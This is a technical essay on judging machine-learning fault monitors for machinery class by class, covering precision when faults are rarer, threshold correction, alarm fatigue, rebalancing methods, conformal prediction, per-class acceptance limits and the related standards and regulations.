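A confidence interval describes how the monitor would do on more samples like those in its test. Service nearly always differs from the test, if only because faults are much rarer. Developers need dozens of cracked shafts for a useful test, so the test set has a much larger share of cracks than a working fleet would produce. Vieira and colleagues note that bearing datasets typically contain more faulty samples than healthy ones, whereas healthy bearings are more common in real use.

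If a fault looks the same in service as in the test set, its recall stays the same, because recall is calculated only from samples that have the fault. Precision also depends on the ratio of samples without the fault to samples with it.

### Precision and F1 when cracks are rarer

Suppose N samples arrive in service and a share p of them are cracks. With a recall of R, the monitor gives NpR correct crack labels. If it also gives that label to a share q of the samples without a crack, it gives N(1 − p)q wrong ones. Precision is the number of correct crack labels divided by the number of all crack labels, and N cancels out:

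precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)q)

This is Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of a label given the fault into the probability of the fault given the label. The gearbox monitor gave the crack label to 2 of the 9,980 samples without a crack, both of them normal, so q is about 0.0002. Here is what to expect from a million samples if R and q stay the same:

| | Same mix as the test set | Cracks 10 times rarer | Cracks 100 times rarer |
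|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cracks | 2,000 | 200 | 20 |
| Correct crack labels | 600 | 60 | 6 |
| Wrong crack labels | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Recall | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| F1 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.05 |

The model is the same in every column, but in the last one only about one crack warning in 34 is correct.

F1 scores from test sets with different shares of faults are therefore not comparable. A second monitor that catches 60% of cracks with the same q would be clearly better than the first. But if its developers tested it on data where cracks are 100 times rarer, its F1 for cracks would be 0.10, against 0.43 for the first monitor on the original test set.

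Other summary scores have the same problem. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), a study of 30 medical image classification tasks, gives the example of a classifier that detects 80% of malignant cases and clears 90% of benign ones. When malignant cases fall from 50% of the samples to 10%, its Matthews correlation coefficient drops from 0.70 to 0.56. F1, calculated from the same rates, drops from 0.84 to 0.59.

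The precision of 0.03 is uncertain because it rests on only two wrong crack labels. The 95% interval for q runs from about 24 to 720 per million, so precision could be between 0.008 and 0.20. Developers can narrow this range by running the monitor on more healthy machines, which are easy to find.

The bearing tests by Vieira and colleagues show how much q can vary between faults. They set the alarm threshold separately for each fault so that recall was 90% on bearings the model had never seen. In the Ottawa dataset, each fault is present in 4 of the 24 test recordings. The last two columns are not in the paper but follow from Bayes' rule:

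| Fault | Share flagged without the fault | Precision at 1 in 6 | Precision at 1 in 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inner ring | 6.5% | 73% | 12% |
| Outer ring | 7.6% | 70% | 11% |
| Ball | 9.1% | 66% | 9% |
| Cage | 46.3% | 28% | 2% |

All four detectors have the same recall, but at 1 in 100 the cage detector would raise about 50 alarms for every real fault it found.

### A rocket engine monitor with too many faults in its data

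*Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (Basora, Bocquet-Nouaille et al., 2025) describes a monitor for the electrically driven valves that control a space launcher's engine. Basora and colleagues trained and tested it on simulated valve movements. One classifier detects whether there is a fault, and a second identifies which fault it is. The simulator produced equal amounts of data for normal operation and for each of three faults, so 75% of the development data is faulty. For a second test set, they report a fault share of 15%.

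| Fault detection | First test set | Second test set |
|---|---:|---:|
| Faulty trajectories missed | 31% | 34% |
| Normal trajectories flagged | 3% | 6% |
| Reported precision | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Giving normal and faulty trajectories equal weight yields a precision of 0.91. If 15% of trajectories were faulty, Bayes' rule would give a precision of about 0.66, so about a third of the alarms would be false.

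The second test set has a different mix of trajectories. It has 900 trajectories, and 19 false alarms at a rate of 6% imply that only about 300 of them are normal. The 15% is a share of the short time windows that the researchers cut the trajectories into, and the longest trajectories in this set are all normal.

Chance is a simpler explanation for the doubled false-alarm rate than the lower share of faults that Basora and colleagues suggest. The rate is calculated only from normal trajectories, so a change in the share of faults cannot alter it by itself. The first test set had 2 false alarms on 60 normal trajectories, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 11.5%.

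The misses are also uneven, so the overall recall of 0.66 does not describe any of the three faults. Most of the faults with excessive load torque, or with all nine simulated quantities out of range, set off the alarm. Faults in the motor's inertia make up the remaining third, so the monitor must have missed most of them. The published detection times suggest that it caught only a handful of roughly 200 in the second test set.

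The change in the share of faults made the monitor's probabilities less accurate. The average gap between the predicted probability of a fault and the observed frequency rose from 0.04 to 0.44. When Basora and colleagues removed the long normal trajectories, the share of faults returned to 75% and the predictions matched the observed frequencies again.

### Correcting the threshold

If only the prevalence has changed, one can correct the probabilities without retraining the model. Let r be the number of faulty samples per normal one in the development data, and r′ the same ratio in service. If the model gives a fault probability of s, the odds of a fault are s / (1 − s) in the development data, and multiplying them by r′/r gives the odds in service. When misses and false alarms cost the same, the alarm should sound if the corrected odds exceed 1, which happens when

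s > r / (r + r′)

*Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives this formula with an example. A model trained on equal numbers of both classes goes into service where positives are four times as common as negatives, so r is 1, r′ is 4, and the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

Basora and colleagues apply the formula to their monitor and get 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.15) = 0.83, but they put in the prevalences instead of the ratios. With 75% faults, r is 3, and with 15% faults, r′ is 0.15/0.85 = 0.176, so the threshold should be 3 / 3.176 = 0.94. The threshold they used, 0.75, is correct if faulty and normal samples are equally common in service.

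They did try a threshold close to the corrected one. Raising it from 0.75 to 0.92 cut the false alarms in the two test sets from 21 to 1, but the share of missed faults rose from about 30% to 40%. (The formula is only a starting point here, because the monitor adds up evidence over successive windows before it raises an alarm.)

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Correcting for the rarity of faults raises the threshold, and treating misses as worse than false alarms lowers it. In the launcher example, the two adjustments cancel out and the threshold returns to 0.5 if a miss is 17 times as bad as a false alarm. Basora and colleagues consider false alarms the more serious error for this monitor, which would justify a threshold higher than 0.94.

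The correction also requires the prevalence in service, which Basora and colleagues say is difficult to estimate in their case. In principle, developers can estimate it from the number of alarms, but this fails for very rare faults. In a million samples, the gearbox monitor would label about 206 as cracks if 20 were cracks, and about 200 if none were. Chance alone typically moves a count of 200 by about 14, which is more than the difference of 6. Without records of confirmed faults, developers can at least report precision over a range of plausible prevalences, as in the gearbox table above.

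### How people respond to false alarms

An alarm prevents a failure only if somebody acts on it. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers usually set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible, so most alarms are false. Operators who see many false alarms may trust the system less and respond more slowly and less often, which psychologists call the cry-wolf phenomenon.

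According to *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*, studies have found that 80% to 99% of hospital alarms are false or clinically insignificant, and that staff silence, ignore or disable them.

*Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* measured how 30 care providers responded to alarms. Half worked with the default alarm settings and half with settings adjusted to the patient's condition, which produced fewer alarms. The second group responded to significantly more of its alarms. Across all 30, the correlation between workload and response rate was −0.54, so workload accounted for 29% of the variation in response. The adjusted alarms may also have been more relevant, so their lower number may not explain the whole difference.

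Evidence from driving is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports an experiment in which participants ignored the warnings even when these were highly reliable. It also cites simulator studies in which false alarms made drivers less likely to comply, and others in which compliance hardly changed. In one study, false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

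For a fault monitor, the recall that matters is that of the monitor and its staff together:

recall of the whole system = recall of the classifier × share of correct alarms that staff act on

If technicians act on only half of the correct crack warnings, the share of cracks caught by the gearbox system falls from 30% to 15%. Lowering the threshold can therefore reduce the number of faults caught if the extra alarms lead staff to ignore more warnings. In the rotorcraft simulation by Wade and colleagues, the informedness threshold detected 96% of faults, while the F1 threshold detected 42% and raised far fewer alarms. If staff act on every alarm under the F1 threshold, the informedness threshold catches more faults only if they act on at least 44% of its correct alarms. Developers should measure the share of correct alarms that staff act on during a trial, since the hospital and driving results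 may not apply to maintenance crews.

### When 3% precision is still worth having

An alarm that is wrong 97% of the time can still be useful if the fault is catastrophic or the check is cheap. Under the gearbox cost matrix, stopping a healthy machine costs 10 units and missing a crack costs 1,000. If cracks are 100 times rarer than in the test set, the six correct warnings per million samples save 6,000 units and the 200 false alarms cost 2,000. The warnings stop being worthwhile when precision falls below about 1%, which happens when cracks are about 300 times rarer than in the test set. If a technician could rule out a crack for 1 unit without stopping the machine, a precision of 0.1% would be enough.

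How often the alarm sounds depends partly on the sampling rate, which precision does not measure. If each gearbox supplies one sample an hour, a million samples cover 114 years of operation, so 200 wrong crack labels amount to fewer than two per gearbox per year. At one sample a second, each gearbox would produce about 17 a day, and people would soon stop responding.

Even a very low false-alarm rate can be too high for a monitor that makes many decisions. The neural network that Oelhaf and colleagues tested on power-line faults labelled only 3 of 117,286 pre-fault windows as faults. But a new window starts every 5 milliseconds, so at this rate a false label would appear about every three minutes. They warn against reading the figure as a false-trip rate, because a real relay uses further logic, which they did not model, to decide whether to disconnect the line.

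The test data also lack harmless disturbances that can resemble faults, such as motors starting or capacitor banks switching. The false-alarm rate in service could therefore be much higher, and the Bayes' rule calculation would be too optimistic because q would have changed as well as p.

### When recall changes too

Recall measured on the test set holds in service only if the faults there resemble those in the test set, and a change in load or speed may be enough to make them differ. *Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems Under Unknown Operating Conditions* (2026) compares several methods on data that include bearing ball faults. Every method had an accuracy of at least 0.998 in one operating condition, but their accuracies ranged from about 0.53 to 0.88 in another. The weakest methods were right about half the time but about 98% confident on average, so an operator could not have detected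 the change from their probabilities.

Sensors change as well. Oelhaf and colleagues trained models on clean signals and tested them on degraded ones, with the mix of classes unchanged:

| Test condition | Macro F1, neural network | Macro F1, gradient boosting |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clean signals | 0.991 | 0.745 |
| Moderate noise | 0.989 | 0.592 |
| Heavy noise | 0.982 | 0.274 |
| Current sensors clipped at 30% of peak | 0.959 | 0.534 |

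Noise that ruined the other model's performance barely affected the neural network. But the model that scores best on clean signals may not be the most robust. When the models had to locate the fault on the line instead of naming it, the neural network was again more accurate on clean signals, but clipping more than doubled its error and raised gradient boosting's by about 40%.

Some changes do little harm. Oelhaf and colleagues also trained both models on faults with lower electrical resistance and tested them on faults with higher resistance, and did the reverse. Macro F1 fell by no more than 0.02 in any of these tests.

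Early faults are probably the most common reason recall falls in service, because faults are usually small when they first appear in the monitor's data. Suppose the monitor detected 5 of 10 large cracks and 1 of 10 small ones in the gearbox test, a recall of 0.30. If nine in ten cracked-shaft samples in service come from small cracks, recall will be 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.14.

Test sets can leave out the mildest faults. In the launcher simulation, load torque is normal up to 110 units, and the faulty cases start at 125. No trajectory has a value in between, so the test cannot show how the monitor handles a fault that has just begun. Developers who simulate faults can fill such gaps and report recall at each severity.

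### Faults that are not on the list

A classifier can identify only the faults on its list. It labels any other fault as normal or as a listed fault, and no row of the confusion matrix records the error. Vieira and colleagues therefore note that, when unlisted faults are possible, a "no fault" result means only that the model detected no known fault. Combinations of faults can also be missing from the list. Vieira and colleagues excluded three bearings with damage to both rings from their tests because three were too few to learn from.

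The launcher study began with ten fault types. Basora and colleagues dropped seven because they were too hard to separate from the other classes, including normal operation. This is reasonable for a first version, but a launcher could still have any of those seven faults, and the reported recall of 0.66 covers only the three that were kept.

One safeguard is to let the monitor reject samples that do not resemble its training data. To test this, developers leave one fault out of training and then run the trained model on samples of it. They count false acceptances, where the model assigns a sample of the unseen fault to a known class, and false rejections, where it rejects a sample from a known class as unfamiliar.

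*Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025) runs this test on a simulated chemical plant with 13 known classes, leaving out one of three faults at a time. The results depend heavily on which fault is missing. This table shows the accuracy of an existing method called MSP, and of the paper's own method, in one pair of operating modes:

| Fault left out of training | MSP | New method |
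|---|---:|---:|
| Loss of a feed stream | 91.9% | 98.2% |
| Varying cooling-water temperature | 87.4% | 98.6% |
| A fault of unspecified cause | 56.9% | 98.1% |

An accuracy of 56.9% is close to total failure on this test. The test uses a tenth of the samples from each known class and all the samples of the unseen fault, so the unseen fault makes up about 43% of it. A method that accepted all of those samples as familiar would still score about 57%. In service, where such a fault would be rare, the same method would have an accuracy of about 98%.

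The paper reports an average false acceptance rate above 50% for the existing methods, although its accuracy figures are consistent with a range of roughly 35% to 60%. The new method averages 1.3%. It divides each known class into clusters, one for each operating mode, and rejects a sample that lies too far from the nearest cluster of its predicted class. A single region for each class would have to cover all the modes, and an unseen fault could easily fall inside it.

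The false acceptance rate counts both misses and misidentifications. It would be better to report the two rates separately for each fault left out, and to give the worst result as well as the average. The test would still cover only faults that somebody thought of.

Test results also depend on how much the unfamiliar samples differ from normal data. Basora and colleagues made theirs by distorting 27 training trajectories, for example by flipping and shifting the signal. Their monitor detected all 27, but they warn that real unfamiliar data may be harder to tell from normal data. Some of the seven fault types they had dropped would have been a harder test.

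Bayes' rule also applies to rejected samples, so most rejections can be false when unseen faults are rare. The new method for the chemical plant wrongly rejects 1.1% of samples from known classes. If that rate held for normal operation, a million samples would produce about 11,000 false rejections, and if 20 of the million came from an unseen fault, only about 0.2% of the rejections would be correct. Stopping the machine at every rejection would be impractical. The launcher monitor only warns the user that the results may be unreliable and continues the diagnosis.

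## Improving the worst class and setting limits for each class

The gearbox monitor catches only 6 of 20 cracked-shaft samples. Before giving up on it, its developers can try to raise that number by changing the training data, the loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) or the rule that turns the model's scores into a label. Much of the gain usually comes from replacing missed cracks with false alarms, so they should also check how many false alarms each change adds.

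### Copying or inventing rare examples

Training adds up the loss over all examples, so repeating an example of a rare fault 20 times makes it count 20 times. The repetition makes the model more likely to predict the fault, but it adds no information about how the fault looks at another speed, in another position or at an earlier stage. In the milling-machine study by Alnahhal and colleagues, the 300 training samples of random failure still came from the same 15 events.

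The effect is easiest to see in k-nearest neighbours, which labelled each sample by a vote among its five closest training samples. If a failure has 20 copies, all five votes near it can come from copies of that one failure. Alnahhal and colleagues found that these clusters were often in the wrong places.

A method called SMOTE invents new examples instead. It picks two similar examples of the same class, a and b, and creates a point between them:

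new example = a + λ(b − a), with λ chosen at random between 0 and 1

SMOTE creates new examples that always lie between existing ones. If all the recorded cracks are near the middle of the shaft, it cannot produce an example of a crack near the end.

Developers can also discard normal samples until the classes are balanced. If the gearbox training data had the same mix as the test set, matching the 20 cracks would mean discarding 8,980 of 9,000 normal samples, which would remove most of the evidence about what healthy machines look like.

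Whether balancing helps depends on the model. *A layered architecture for log analysis in complex IT systems* (2025) tests it on models that search computer logs for the lines that reveal the cause of a failure. It significantly improved what the paper calls recall for a decision tree and a random forest, but had no observable benefit for a support vector machine. (The paper's definitions of precision and recall appear to be swapped, so the improvement was probably in precision.)

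### Weighting the loss

Developers can get the same emphasis without copies by multiplying the loss on each class by a weight. Alnahhal and colleagues started from a common formula:

weight = total samples / (number of classes × samples in the class)

With about 8,000 training samples and seven classes, the formula gives weights of roughly 0.15 for normal samples, 34 for tool wear and 76 for random failures. Limiting the weights to between 0.3 and 3 made every type of failure count 10 times as much as normal operation. The formula alone would have made random failures count about 500 times as much.

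Giving a class ten times the weight should have about the same effect as including ten copies of each of its examples. For logistic regression it did, with almost equal recall for tool wear. For XGBoost, copying changed macro F1 considerably, but weighting changed neither macro F1 nor the pattern of errors. The weights may never have been passed to that model.

Copying and weighting both distort the probabilities. If each crack counts 20 times, the model's odds of a crack are about 20 times too high, so a true chance of 1% appears as 17%. Basora and colleagues point out that moving the threshold corrects for imbalance without this distortion. For a flexible model with plenty of data, the two approaches give nearly the same labels, and moving the threshold is simpler. Weighting can help more when a model is too simple to fit every class well, because it changes which classes the model fits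 best.

### Shifting the scores by class frequency

Logit adjustment builds a similar shift into training. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a class before converting the scores into probabilities. *Learning under Localized Minority Imbalance* (2026) gives a form that adds τ log π to each logit during training, where π is the share of training samples in the class and τ is normally 1. This lowers the logits of rare classes the most, so the model has to learn higher raw scores for them. The adjustment is removed in service, so the model predicts rare classes more often. Training the model normally and then dividing each probability by π^τ has much the same effect.

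In the gearbox data, normal samples are 450 times as common as cracks. With τ = 1, the classifier chooses "shaft crack" over "normal" once the probability of a crack exceeds about 0.2%. According to *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (2025), a form of this method leads to the lowest possible balanced error, which is 1 minus macro recall, given enough data. But with τ = 1, one missed crack counts as much as 450 false alarms. The ratio in the gearbox cost matrix is 100, which corresponds to a threshold of about 1%, and setting τ to 0.75 would come close to that.

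*Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) measures the effect of training that favors rare classes, though on biological cells rather than faults. Averaged over nine settings, a loss that gives rare classes more weight raised their recall by 0.054 and precision by 0.031 compared with ordinary training. Logit adjustment raised recall by a similar amount but gave rare classes the lowest precision of the six losses tested. The paper attributes this to a shifted threshold rather than better separation of the classes. Results for common classes hardly changed under any of the six losses, so a summary score dominated by those classes would have hidden most of the difference.

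### Training on the worst class

A more direct method calculates each class's average loss during training and keeps raising the weight of whichever class has the highest. On the gearbox data, this would shift weight to cracks until another class had an equally high loss. Few experiments on fault data seem to report per-class recall under this method, so its trade-offs are harder to judge.

Giving more weight to the class with the highest loss can fail in two opposite ways. If the model memorises the few training cracks, their loss falls almost to zero and the weight moves to other classes, however badly the model does on new cracks. The second problem is a class that no model can recognise, such as the random failures in the milling data, which look just like normal operation. If a model labels a share q of the samples that look normal as "random failure", its recall is q for random failures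 and at most 1 − q for normal samples. The lower of the two recalls can therefore be at most 0.5, and reaching that means flagging half of all healthy machines.

### Capping the error of chosen classes

None of these methods promises a particular recall. In Neyman–Pearson classification, developers start by choosing the classes that matter most and the highest error rate they will accept for each. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) defines the task as finding the classifier that

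minimises ρ₁e₁ + … + ρₖeₖ, subject to eᵢ ≤ αᵢ for every capped class i

Here eᵢ is the error rate of class i, or 1 minus its recall, αᵢ is its cap, and ρᵢ is a weight that the developers choose. *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021) solves this by turning the caps into costs. Each capped class gets an extra penalty, λᵢ, and the classifier chooses the class with the highest value of

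(ρᵢ + λᵢ) × probability of class i / prevalence of class i

The penalty is zero if the class already meets its miss-rate cap. Otherwise it rises until the cap just holds. With equal weights and no caps, the rule is the same as logit adjustment with τ = 1. An operator who cannot say how many false alarms a missed crack is worth can instead state a tolerable miss rate, then work out the trade-off it implies. If that trade-off looks absurd, or if two faults overlap so much that no classifier can meet both caps, the limits or the sensors need to change.

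The cap's reliability also depends on the data used to set the threshold. Suppose the developers want to miss at most 10% of cracks, and set the threshold just low enough to catch all the cracks they held back for this purpose. With 20 held-back cracks, there is a 12% chance that the true miss rate exceeds 10%, and it again takes 29 to bring that chance below 5%.

When labels are wrong, meeting a cap can cause many false alarms. In the earlier example, 9 of the 29 recorded cracks were really normal samples. To match 90% of the recorded crack labels, the monitor would have to label at least 27 of those samples as cracks, including at least 7 of the 9 normal ones. A threshold low enough to do that would probably flag most healthy machines.

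### Returning a set of labels

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels, such as "normal or shaft crack", instead of a single one. The class-conditional version aims to include the true label at a chosen rate within every class. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) and *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes* (2026) give the steps:

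1. Hold back some labelled samples for calibration.
2. Give each one a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to its true class.
3. Sort the n scores of each class from low to high. The threshold for the class is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the tolerated error rate.
4. For a new sample, calculate a score for every possible class, and include each class whose score is no higher than its threshold.

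Ordinary conformal prediction uses one threshold for all classes and guarantees only how often its prediction sets contain the true label overall. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) notes that common classes dominate this rate because each class is weighted by its prevalence. A gearbox classifier's sets could therefore contain the true label 99% of the time and still miss every crack. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* reports the same problem in drug discovery, where a single threshold included the rarer class too seldom and separate thresholds for each class corrected this.

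With 20 cracks for calibration, the promise soon runs out:

| Promised rate for cracks | Position of the threshold | Cracks whose sets include the crack label |
|---:|---:|---|
| 80% | 17th of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| 90% | 19th of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 95% | 20th of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 99% | 21st, which does not exist | all, because every set includes it |

*Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) explains that a class needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration samples to get a finite threshold. To guarantee 99% coverage (α = 0.01) for shaft cracks, that means 99 crack samples. With fewer, the prediction set includes "shaft crack" for every sample, healthy or not, so the monitor meets the guarantee but gives no information about cracks.

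Even the 90% coverage guarantee could be impractical. To meet it, the threshold must be loose enough to include "shaft crack" in the prediction sets for at least 8 of the 9 cracks that the monitor labels normal. If a third of healthy samples look at least as crack-like as the least obvious crack it covers, a third of healthy machines will also get "shaft crack" in their sets. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between small sets and reliable coverage of rare classes.

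The guaranteed rate is also an average over many possible calibration sets. With 20 independent cracks in the calibration set and a guaranteed rate of 90%, the true rate has a 39% chance of being below 90% and a 5% chance of being below 78%.

Some methods set a class's threshold using data from other classes. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* describes pooling classes with similar scores. If a class has too few samples to group, its threshold comes from all the calibration data, which in the gearbox would be mostly normal samples. *Predicted Class Correction* estimates missing thresholds from the model's parameters. On image classes with no calibration examples, this raised the coverage of the worst class by 0.058, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.110. This may be useful with a thousand image classes, but a coverage guarantee for cracks should not depend on data from other faults.

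Both Neyman–Pearson caps and conformal sets assume that service data resemble the calibration data within each class. Their guarantees still hold if cracks become rarer, because each class has its own limit, but not if the cracks in service are smaller than those used for calibration. Repeated samples from one shaft also weaken the guarantees. If the 20 samples came from four shafts, and samples from the same shaft always got the same score, the highest nontrivial guarantee would be about 80%.

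### Accepting or rejecting a monitor class by class

Whatever method they use, developers can set limits before the final test and accept a monitor only if it meets all of them:

1. For each dangerous fault, the lower 95% confidence bound on recall must reach a minimum.
2. The upper bound on the false-alarm rate must stay below a ceiling.
3. If several models pass, the one with the lowest expected cost wins.

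The minimum recall should follow from how often the operator can tolerate a mishandled fault:

minimum recall = 1 − tolerable rate of mishandled faults / rate at which the fault occurs

If a fleet develops one crack per 100 gearbox-years and the operator can tolerate one mishandled crack per 1,000, the minimum is 0.90.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) also starts from a safety target. Its example is an aircraft system that detects "no entry" signs at airports and warns the crew. The safety assessment allows the system to fail to detect signs on 4 in 10,000 flights. A flight passes two signs on average, so Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000 for each sign. The system gets 12 images of each sign. If one detection were enough and the images were independent, it could miss the sign in 49% of images and still meet the target. But 12 images of one sign in the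 same fog are not independent, so the real requirement for each image is stricter.

Here are some invented limits for the gearbox monitor, with one-sided 95% bounds:

| Limit | Test result | Bound | Verdict |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Shaft crack: recall of at least 0.90 | 6 of 20 | 0.14 | Fail |
| Bearing wear: recall of at least 0.85 | 169 of 180 | 0.90 | Pass |
| False alarms: at most 1% of normal samples | 50 of 9,000 | 0.70% | Pass |
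| Needless crack stops: at most 0.1% of normal samples | 2 of 9,000 | 0.07% | Pass |

The monitor fails on cracks. Counting any fault label as a success would raise the result to 11 of 20, but the lower bound would still be only 0.35. More testing is unlikely to help, because the upper end of the interval for crack recall is 0.54, far below 0.90.

Cost comes last because a low total can hide a weak class, as it did for the Scania trucks. The lower bound on recall for the most urgent trucks is 0.66 for Kim and Kim's model and 0.75 for the more expensive XGBoost model. If the minimum were 0.70, only the XGBoost model would meet it. (A ceiling on false alarms might then rule that one out as well, since it flags most healthy trucks.)

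Wade and colleagues report that the US Army's new gearbox model also had to outperform the physics-based detector already on the aircraft. This extra condition is sensible whenever a new monitor will replace one that works.

### Limits that the data cannot demonstrate

One objection is that no monitor could pass the crack limit on this test, since even detecting all 20 cracks would only show that recall is at least 0.86. Pai's target is far harder to demonstrate, as it would take about 15,000 encounters with signs without a miss.

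But lowering the limit would not make the monitor safer. If the data cannot show a recall of 0.90, the operator can keep inspecting shafts as if the crack label did not exist, use crack warnings only as an additional check, and cut back inspections only once the limit is met. In Pai's example, pilots similarly still look for the signs themselves, and the assessment rates the loss of the warning as minor, which permits a failure rate as high as one in 1,000 flight hours. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency applies similar reasoning to AI tools in a paper for aviation authorities, which suggests that a tool may need no formal qualification if its outputs are fully and independently verified (EASA, 2026).

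When each class has its own limit, a good monitor may fail one of them by chance. Suppose a monitor's true recall is 0.99 for each of three dangerous faults, and the minimum for each is 0.90. If the test has 29 cases of each fault and allows no misses, the monitor meets all three limits 42% of the time. With 46 cases of each fault and one miss allowed for each, it meets them 79% of the time. Developers should therefore collect more cases and set limits only for faults that need them.

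Setting several limits does not require the developers to tighten the confidence level, because a monitor must pass all of them. If its true recall for cracks is below the minimum, it has at most a 5% chance of passing the crack limit, and therefore at most a 5% chance of being accepted. Testing many models, however, increases the chance that an inadequate one passes. If 20 models all fall just short on cracks and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes by luck is 64%. The developers should therefore test the model they choose again on fresh data.

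### A separate detector for cracks

If retraining does not help enough, engineers can add a rule just for cracks. A growing crack changes the vibration at multiples of the rotation frequency, so the rule could raise an alarm when vibration at twice that frequency rises a set amount above the machine's baseline. Engineers can choose this amount using physics and data from healthy operation, which leaves all the recorded cracks for testing.

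If the machine stops whenever either detector gives a crack warning, then

combined recall = classifier recall + (1 − classifier recall) × share of its missed cracks that the rule catches

The last term needs to be measured because a rule that catches 6 of 20 cracks adds nothing if the classifier already catches the same 6. If the rule instead catches 12 of the 14 that the classifier misses, combined recall rises from 0.30 to 0.90 (18/20). The lower confidence bound is still only 0.72, which is too low to establish that the system meets the limit.

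The false alarms of the two detectors also add up. The classifier triggered needless stops on 2 of 9,000 healthy samples. One more from the rule would keep the upper bound on the false-alarm rate below 0.1%, but two more would push it just above. Testing on more healthy machines could show whether the true rate is acceptable. Using a separate sensor for each detector would also help, because two detectors that share a faulty sensor can fail together.

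### What standards and regulators ask for

Current rules ask developers to justify their choice of score but mostly let them choose the score and its minimum value. The most specific document is ISO/IEC TS 4213:2022, which the Bureau of Indian Standards also published unchanged as *Assessment of Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2023). It advises against comparing models by accuracy unless the classes are reasonably balanced. Developers must report why they chose a macro, weighted or micro average, and should report counts of correct and incorrect labels. The document sets no minimum recall for any class, so a model can score well overall while doing badly on one class. In an example in the annex, one class has an F1 of 19.8% while the weighted F1 is 87.6%.

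A full international standard will replace it and also cover tasks such as regression and recommendation. The draft, listed in DIN's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* (2026), was not yet final in November 2026.

For cars, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, has sections on quantitative targets, metrics and thresholds. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) says developers should derive AI safety requirements from sources such as the safety analysis and the safety requirements assigned to the AI system. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. That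 translation is the hard part of setting a minimum recall. DPS's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* (2026) reports that a full standard is at a very early stage, with a preliminary project registered in March 2026.

In aviation, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a third issue of its technical guidance in June 2026. Both were still proposals in September 2026. According to *AI Safety* (2025), the guidance asks applicants to link an AI system's performance metrics to the safety assessment. Pai, writing before the third issue, criticised the guidance for not explaining which metrics to choose or what values are acceptable. Naming one metric for every system would not solve this because, as Wade and colleagues warn authorities, a mandated metric can strongly influence where developers set the threshold.

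The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its obligations apply in phases. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", though not every fault monitor counts as high-risk. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The article does not name a metric, set a minimum or require results by class. The gearbox developers could therefore declare an accuracy of 0.989 without mentioning cracks, although a regulator might well dispute that this level is appropriate.

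### A results table for each class

Developers can publish the class-level results in a small table whatever the rules require. This one uses the gearbox results, with one-sided 95% bounds and the invented limits from above:

| True class | Cases | Correct | Misidentified | Missed | Recall (lower bound) | Precision in test | Minimum recall | Verdict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Sensor drift | 500 | 480 | 5 | 15 | 0.96 (0.94) | 0.95 | none | – |
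| Imbalance | 300 | 285 | 7 | 8 | 0.95 (0.92) | 0.93 | none | – |
| Bearing wear | 180 | 169 | 4 | 7 | 0.94 (0.90) | 0.88 | 0.85 | Pass |
| Shaft crack | 20 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 0.30 (0.14) | 0.75 | 0.90 | Fail |
| Broken gear tooth | 0 | – | – | – | – | – | not set | Not tested |

Normal samples: 9,000, with 50 false alarms (0.56%, upper bound 0.70%), including 2 needless crack stops.

The last row is for a known fault that the monitor has no label for. Below the table, the developers should give:

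- the number of separate machines behind each count, and whether any of them were also in the training data
- how many cases were natural, seeded or simulated, and how severe the faults were
- the alarm threshold and the data used to set it
- the expected precision at the prevalence in service, or over a range if nobody knows it
- the full confusion matrix, with its axes labelled
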